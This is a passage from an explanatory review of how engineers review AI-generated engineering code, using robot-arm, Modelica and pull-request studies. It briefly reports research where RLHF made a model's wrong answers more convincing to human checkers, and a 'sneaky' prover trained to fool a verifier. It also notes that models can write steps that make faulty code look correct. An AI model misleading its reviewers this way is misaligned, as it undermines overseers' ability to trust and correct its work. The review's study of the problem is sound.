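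| Intermediate | 0.33 | 0.04 | +37.9% |
| Expert | 0.25 | 0.36 | −13.4% |

The errors are mistakes in using ParaPy. A feature counts as complete if its code runs, even if the geometry is wrong. The overall score is weighted 40% on lines of code per minute, 35% on whether the result works as intended and 25% on code quality. Participants can raise it by producing more code, so it is a poor measure of how well people check code.

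Hof suggests that intermediate users gained most because they knew enough to judge the code but still needed help with the framework, while experts reviewed less carefully under time pressure. Several participants also copied complete programs from the agent meant for explanations, which lacked the other agent's tools for writing ParaPy code. These explanations are plausible, particularly as reviewers in most organisations are also short of time, but Hof doesn't report a direct measure of how carefully anyone reviewed.

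Nine people took part, divided among three levels of experience, so one or two of them could account for the experts' decline. The decline also depends on the measure, since experts made more errors per feature with the agents but fewer per 100 lines (4.15, down from 6.25). Hof trusts the figure per feature more, because redundant lines lower the rate per 100 lines without improving the program.

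Only one participant produced a fully correct result, after repeatedly returning the code to the agent with detailed descriptions of what was wrong, especially the position and orientation of parts. The task normally takes an expert about two hours, but the participant finished within 20 minutes. The agents were poor at placing parts in three dimensions, and the participant could make up for this by recognising misplaced parts. This is a single case, but it suggests that an image of the geometry could be useful for engineers to check.

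### When explanations make people less careful

A clear explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. People were more likely to accept a recommendation when the system explained it, whether or not it was right. Those who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the recommendations.

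Training a model to win people's approval can have a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to check answers a model gave before and after such training. One of the two tasks was programming. The trained model was no better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often.

Neither experiment used derivations or class structures, but some comments from the data analysis study suggest the same thing could happen with them. One participant tended to "just go with it" when the chat tool listed assumptions that users couldn't edit, but was more critical of the ones they could edit. Another felt less need to check the final result after inspecting each step in Stepwise. In engineering code, checking the final result less could leave integration errors unnoticed.

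An engineer can make this less likely by working out an expected result before reading the model's derivation. For the arm, that could be the position of the hand when a is 90° and b is zero. The engineer can then check the derivation against a result that the model's wording could not have influenced. None of these studies tested this precaution, but it takes less than a minute.

### Training models to write steps that people can check

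Developers can also train a model to make its steps easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned rewards when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, and the "sneaky" prover earned them when the verifier accepted its wrong ones. They repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier kept learning from new attempts to fool it.

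People with limited time then judged solutions from different stages of training. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although no person had taken part in the game. When the researchers trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. This is the most direct evidence that training can improve how well people check solutions, as opposed to how well they think they check them.

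In the experiment, people also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The method can make wrong solutions more convincing as well as making correct ones clearer, so its effect depends on which version the user receives. The training also relies on short solutions and known answers, which grade-school problems have. To train on derivations of new mechanisms, someone would first have to supply many problems with reliable answers. The verifier would have to recognise a wrong coordinate frame or a missing solution, as well as faulty arithmetic.

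### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave engineers programs with planted physical errors and compared reviewers who had intermediate artifacts with reviewers who had only the code. The arm program is small enough for such an experiment, and the faults could be ones that appear in different places:

| Planted fault | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|
| Derivation and code both use b in place of a + b | In the short formula, or in one line of the code |
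| Derivation is correct, but the code uses b in place of a + b | Only in the code or its results |
| Second link is 0.99 m long, but the program uses 1 m | In the list of constants, with the drawing to compare |
| Elbow limits are in degrees, but the solver uses radians | In the interfaces, or in two separate parts of the code |
| Solver misses the solution at 180° | In the derivation, or by testing that exact case |

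The participants should be engineers who know mechanics, including some who rarely program. The researchers would randomly assign them to review either the code alone or the code with its derivation, class structure and helper tests. Both groups would have the same problem statement, drawing and total time, and both could run the program. Time used to read the derivation would therefore reduce the time left for the code. A third group could receive the code with an ordinary explanation of the same length as the added material. If this group did as well as the group with the derivation, class structure and tests, the benefit would come from having more to read rather than from having separate pieces to check.

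Half of the programs that reviewers check should be correct. Suppose that, out of ten faulty and ten correct programs, reviewers with the artifacts reject eight faulty ones and four correct ones, while reviewers with only the code reject six faulty ones and one correct one. The reviewers with the artifacts catch two more faulty programs but wrongly reject three more correct ones, so they make 14 right decisions instead of 15. That could still be worthwhile for a robot that works beside people, but for a rough simulation, using the artifacts might waste more time than it saves.

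Reviewers should also have to say what is wrong. Otherwise, someone who rejects a program because of an unfamiliar variable name would get credit for finding an error in the geometry. The researchers could ask reviewers how confident they are in each decision, then compare how often they were right when they said they were sure.

The results should be reported separately for each kind of fault, because an average could hide opposite effects. If the formula is wrong, for example with b in place of a + b, a derivation should make the error easier to find. If the formula is right but the code is wrong, the same derivation might make reviewers less likely to notice the error, because they have just confirmed that the mathematics is correct.

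## What step-by-step review costs and which errors it misses

Reviewing intermediate artifacts takes expert time whether or not it helps people find errors. Some errors get past every review because they arise between artifacts that are each correct, or concern something no artifact covers.

### Tokens, waiting, expert hours and rework

Tokens are usually the smallest cost of step-by-step review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that put no limit on its developers' use of AI coding tools. Its spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If a staged process doubled the April figure, the extra $856 would pay for less than nine hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, the rate that Wan, Lu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Automating Modelica Module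 Generation Using Large Language Models*.

Waiting time depends mostly on how quickly people respond. A model may write a helper function in a few minutes and then wait for the engineer to return from a meeting. If a project needs four approvals and each takes three hours to arrive, the delay is 12 hours, however fast the model is. Software can also add delays. Wan and colleagues report that repeatedly loading a simulation library slowed each round of testing and correction.

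The time needed for rework is the hardest to predict. Suppose reviewers spend an hour on the derivation, an hour on the class structure, two hours on the helpers and two on the assembled program. If the last test shows that the angle b is defined incorrectly, they may have to repeat all six hours. A fault inside one helper would require much less rework, so the derivation deserves the most careful review, and tests that a computer can rerun are more useful than checks that a person has to repeat.

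### Expert hours in a building-control study

Wan and colleagues give figures for expert time, although most are estimates. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write five Modelica control modules for building equipment, including one that switches a chiller on and off and one that sets cooling-tower fan speed. The model divided each task into submodules, and a search found matching components in an existing library. The model then wrote the code, OpenModelica compiled and simulated it, and the model used the error messages to correct it.

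Two experts judged whether the finished modules behaved correctly. In the best version of the process, they accepted 25 of 30, or 83%. The five they rejected were all for either the cooling-tower fans or chilled-water requests. The experts estimated that each faulty module would take one to eight hours to repair.

Wan and colleagues report that the process cut development time from 10–20 hours per module to 4–6. The 10–20 hour figure was not measured, and it exceeds the two experts' own estimates of 6–8 and 8–12 hours. If the lower estimate is right, the process may have saved only an hour or two on some modules. They also put the saving at 40–60%, although a drop from 10 hours to 4 would be 60%, and a drop from 20 to 6 would be 70%. The process probably saves time, but how much is uncertain, and an eight-hour repair could cancel out the saving.

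The experts reviewed finished modules, so the study doesn't show how much effort reviewing each step would have taken or saved. It does show that some faults needed an expert, such as several controllers that acted in the wrong direction. One controller closed a bypass valve when the water flow was too low, but the valve has to stay open until enough water is flowing. A language model that evaluated the modules could find compilation errors but could not reliably judge behaviour. Even the experts disagreed about two of the five modules in one comparison. Wan and colleagues recommend stating in the interface whether a larger signal opens or closes a device, then running a short simulation to confirm the direction.

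### What happened to review when output doubled

He and colleagues studied a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

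| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Written feedback grew because there were more reviewers, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, so these figures don't measure exactly how much scrutiny the code lost.

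Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but counting reversals misses unnoticed faults and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase in output. With stricter controls, output rose by an estimated factor of 1.46 rather than doubling.

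A team that adds artifact reviews to this workload needs more hours for review. If it asks the same people to approve derivations, class structures and helpers as well as code, many of those approvals may become silent too.

### How many faults survive review

A simple model shows how much artifact review could help. Suppose each artifact has a chance p of containing a fault, and review catches a share d of the faults. The chance that an artifact still has a fault after review is p(1 − d). For n artifacts, the chance that at least one fault survives is:

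1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

The table uses invented values. Each of three artifacts has a 10% chance of a fault. Code review catches 40% of these faults, and artifact review catches 70%. The last column adds a 10% chance of an integration fault, which code review also catches 40% of the time. Artifact review always misses it because each part is correct on its own.

| Review | Some fault survives, three artifacts | Some fault survives, integration fault included |
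|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 34% |
| Code review | 17% | 22% |
| Artifact review | 9% | 18% |
| Artifact review and a test of the whole program | 9% | 11% |

Artifact review leaves roughly half the risk that code review does if there are no integration faults. Integration faults raise its risk to 18% (1 − 0.97³ × 0.9), which removes most of that advantage, so artifact review also needs a check of the assembled program. The last row assumes a whole-program test that catches 70% of integration faults and nothing else.

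The result depends heavily on the detection rates, which no study has measured for engineering code. When integration faults are included, artifact review has to catch about 54% of the faults in the artifacts to match code review with a 40% detection rate. Reviewers who approve a derivation after a quick glance could easily fall below 54%.

### When the checks share a mistake

The formula assumes that a fault in one artifact doesn't make a fault in another more likely, and that a reviewer who misses one fault is no more likely to miss the next. Shared mistakes break both assumptions. Suppose the derivation, the code and the tests are all based on the same misreading of the angle b. If three checks each caught 70% of faults independently, all three would miss this one 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If a fault that passes the first check always passes the other two, all three would miss it 30% of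 the time.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured how often programs share mistakes by repeating a 1986 experiment on N-version programming. This method runs several separately written programs on the same input and takes the majority answer. Coding agents from five systems wrote programs in three languages from one specification for a missile-launch decision. The 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent.

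Many of the faulty programs had the same error in geometry. Whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius depends on the smallest circle that contains them, but these programs used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. An engineer who tried three points almost in a line, as in the limiting-case checks on the arm, would see the difference at once. Random tests are much less likely to reveal it. With 200 random tests, there is only about an 8% chance of finding a fault that shows up on 419 inputs in a million, the number of shared failures within each language.

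Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. In a wider test, described in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct results from 88% to 91%, which was only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. An engineer who wants a second opinion on a derivation is therefore better off asking a different model, although agreement between models is not proof.

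### Requirements and divisions that nobody questioned

An expert can approve every artifact without noticing that something is missing from the problem statement. Suppose a cable runs through the arm's base joint. The arm's equations treat 0° and 360° as the same angle, but the cable twists further with each turn in the same direction and eventually breaks. If the problem statement doesn't limit the number of turns, the derivation, helpers and tests can all be correct and the program can still break the cable.

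*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) describes this problem in generated Python libraries. Researchers ran tests that people had written separately, and 33 of 40 modules didn't match them because the tests needed function names that the specifications had left open. The generated code could satisfy its own contract but not be usable in place of the original library. The most important remedy was to settle the contracts before generating code and send questions about the specification to people.

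Faults of this kind are common in larger programs. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) reports that in 82.8% of failures, the program did not meet its requirements or had problems with qualities such as robustness and performance. In the other 17.2%, it failed to build or load.

The division into parts can also be wrong. Models that generated whole repositories for *RealBench* (2026) left out needed modules, added unnecessary ones and had trouble breaking complex functions into simpler ones. In engineering code, the division may hide a physical connection, such as the rod drive that makes the elbow's range depend on the shoulder. Separate classes for the two joints, each with its own limits, would still pass their tests. A reviewer has to check the class structure itself, because testing each class only confirms that it follows the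 plan.

### Faults between correct parts

The arm's solver can cause a serious integration error even if it contains no mistake. Suppose `Solver.solve` returns both solutions sorted by a, with angles between −180° and 180°, and the main program always takes the first. The hand is moving in a circle around the base with the elbow bent at 90°. When the direction to the hand is 134°, the first solution is (89°, 90°). At 136°, it is (−179°, −90°), because the other solution's a has passed 180° and wrapped to −179°, which moves that solution to the front of the list.

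Both answers are correct, but switching from one to the other swings the elbow through 180° while the hand moves only about 5 cm, and the arm may hit whatever is beside it. Tests of the solver will pass, and so will tests of the main program that replace the solver with a substitute that always returns the same answer. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026) notes that tests with such substitutes don't exercise the real interactions between components. A test that follows a full circle and limits how far each joint can move between neighbouring points would find the fault.

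Recent models also have more trouble with combined problems than with the same kinds of problem one at a time. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) built coding tasks by joining existing ones. In one kind of task, a model had to repair several bugs whose fixes affected the same files. For the strongest model, the sharpest drop across the four kinds of task was from solving 94% of single problems to solving 35% of tasks that combined three. If success on each part were independent, the combined rate would be about 83% (0.94³). The tasks were not engineering simulations, but the results show why a high success rate on individual helpers is weak evidence that the assembled program will work.

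### Trouble that appears only when the program runs

A derivation can be exact and still lead to calculations that a computer or a machine can't carry out. When both links are 1 m long, the hand's distance from the base is 2 cos(b/2), so moving the hand outward at speed v requires the elbow to turn at v / sin(b/2). At 0.1 m/s, this is about 8° per second when b is 90°, but about 660° per second, or nearly two full turns each second, when b is 1°. The controller will command that speed even though the motor may not be able to reach it.

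Comparisons between nearly equal numbers can also produce inconsistent results. In the missile-launch experiment, some programs tested an angle directly, while others tested 360° minus that angle. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but the specification required comparisons to ignore small relative differences, so their results disagreed in very close cases. Ron and colleagues trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the specification, which a reviewer who checked only the algebra would have missed.

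*ModiGen* (Xiang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how many generated Modelica components passed each stage of testing. GPT-4o's components loaded in 95.6% of attempts, but only 50.2% were also internally consistent, 27.4% completed a simulation, and 24.4% behaved as expected. Some failed because their equations had no unique solution or the solver could not solve them numerically. GPT-4o is an older model and these rates are out of date, but the stages are still useful for testing newer models.

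The real machine may also differ from its model. *ModuLoop* compared three ways of finding positions that a robot arm could reach. Calculations from the arm's geometry and joint limits were accurate 56.7% of the time. Checking the inverse kinematics on the real robot raised this to 83.3%, and testing positions in a simulator raised it to 100%. Much of the difference comes from collisions, which the geometric calculations leave out. The simulator can detect collisions only with objects someone has included in it. Wrong constants recalled from memory can cause similar errors even without obstacles.

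Software versions cause another kind of mismatch. One ModuLoop program called a function that the robot's installed version of a vision library didn't have. Wan and colleagues found that their model mixed components from two versions of the same Modelica library. Reviewers can't find either fault by reading the derivation, but running the program on the intended computer usually reveals it.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

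Language models write tests that detect fewer faults when they have already seen the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected wrong programs from five language models and asked the same models to write tests. Tests written in a fresh session with only the task description detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the faulty program was already in the conversation.

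Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not remove the problem. The models often wrote more tests, but the tests still found fewer faults. Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers excluded faults that were easy to find. Even so, engineers can take a simple precaution based on this comparison by having the tests written in a new session that includes the requirements but not the code.

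This precaution doesn't help if the tests are based on an approved derivation that is wrong, so at least one expected result should come from another source, such as a drawing, a measurement or an established program. Tests from the same model are still worth running, since *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that they catch some errors. But a model's measured success rate can be up to 40% higher on its own tests than on the correct ones. For example, a solver that misses an answer at one exact angle could pass all of the model's own tests.

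A model can also write steps that make faulty code look correct, so approval of the steps should never replace tests of the code.

### When the extra review pays

Comparing the expected hours lost gives a rough way to choose between artifact review and code review. In the invented example with integration faults, artifact review leaves an 18% chance of a surviving fault, compared with 22% for code review. If artifact review takes three more expert hours, it saves time only when a surviving fault would lead to more than about 74 hours of lost time. A loss that large is unlikely for a plot in a weekly report but quite possible for a robot that could damage a production line. The risk of injury is a reason to review even when the expected loss of time is small.

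Review is easier to justify when the approved work is reused. If ten programs depend on the same inverse kinematics solver, the three hours are spread over all of them, and the threshold falls to about seven hours per program. Stable physics also allows reuse. The geometry of a robot arm stays the same for years, so the approved equations remain useful while the software around them changes. In an early experiment where the team changes the mechanism every day, the derivation may be out of date before anyone finishes reviewing it.

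The method also needs an available expert who can judge the artifact. A building engineer can recognise that a plan moves a valve the wrong way, but a programmer with no experience of building controls may approve it because its code is tidy. Others who trust that approval could then become less careful. If no suitable expert is available, the team would do better to spend its time measuring and testing the whole program.

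### When a test of the whole is cheaper

The results of some programs are much easier to check than their steps. If a program calculates a camera's position relative to a robot, an engineer can use it to send the arm to several known points and measure any error with a ruler. If the arm is accurate across the whole workspace, the engineer may not need to review the matrix calculations. The same applies to a simulation that has to match an exact solution or reliable measurements.

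A test is enough only if it covers the conditions in which the program will run and failing it is harmless. Testing the camera program at one point would miss a rotation error that grows with distance. Testing a crane controller by letting it drop a load would be unacceptable. For the crane, it makes sense to review the derivation and use a simulator before the first run on the machine.

Engineers can combine the approaches by starting with one request and a good test of the whole program, then asking for a derivation and separate helpers only if the program fails or the test leaves important conditions unchecked. This avoids spending effort on derivations and helpers that nobody needs. It is less suitable for code that will control dangerous equipment, where the team should confirm that the physics is correct before running anything.

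### Agents that write faster than people read

When agents work for hours without supervision, it is impractical for experts to approve every helper function. Early mistakes also do more damage, because an agent can build a whole night's work on a wrong coordinate frame. Experts' time is therefore better spent on the few artifacts that the rest of the work depends on, such as the problem statement, the derivation, the constants and the acceptance tests.

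Human review is already less common where people rely heavily on agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories of organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, but below 30% of those from people who operate fleets of agents. This group's rate was already lower, at about 50%, in early 2024, before such agents were in use. The figures count formal reviews and don't measure how well anyone understood the code.

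AI-written code may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such difference in rounds at their company, though reviewers there wrote more comments on AI-generated code and took longer to review it.

Many developers also use AI to review code. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. This can save time, but a reviewer who reads only an AI summary may miss a mistake that appears in both the summary and the code. Testing the code against an independently calculated answer is a better safeguard.

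He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to set targets for the depth of review as well as for output. For the arm, a team could let an agent change the plotting code whenever the tests pass but require an engineer's approval for any change to the equations, joint limits or link lengths. The agent could do other work while it waits. If the queue of changes awaiting approval keeps growing, the team should slow the agent down or narrow its task, because a longer queue will tempt people to approve artifacts they haven't read.
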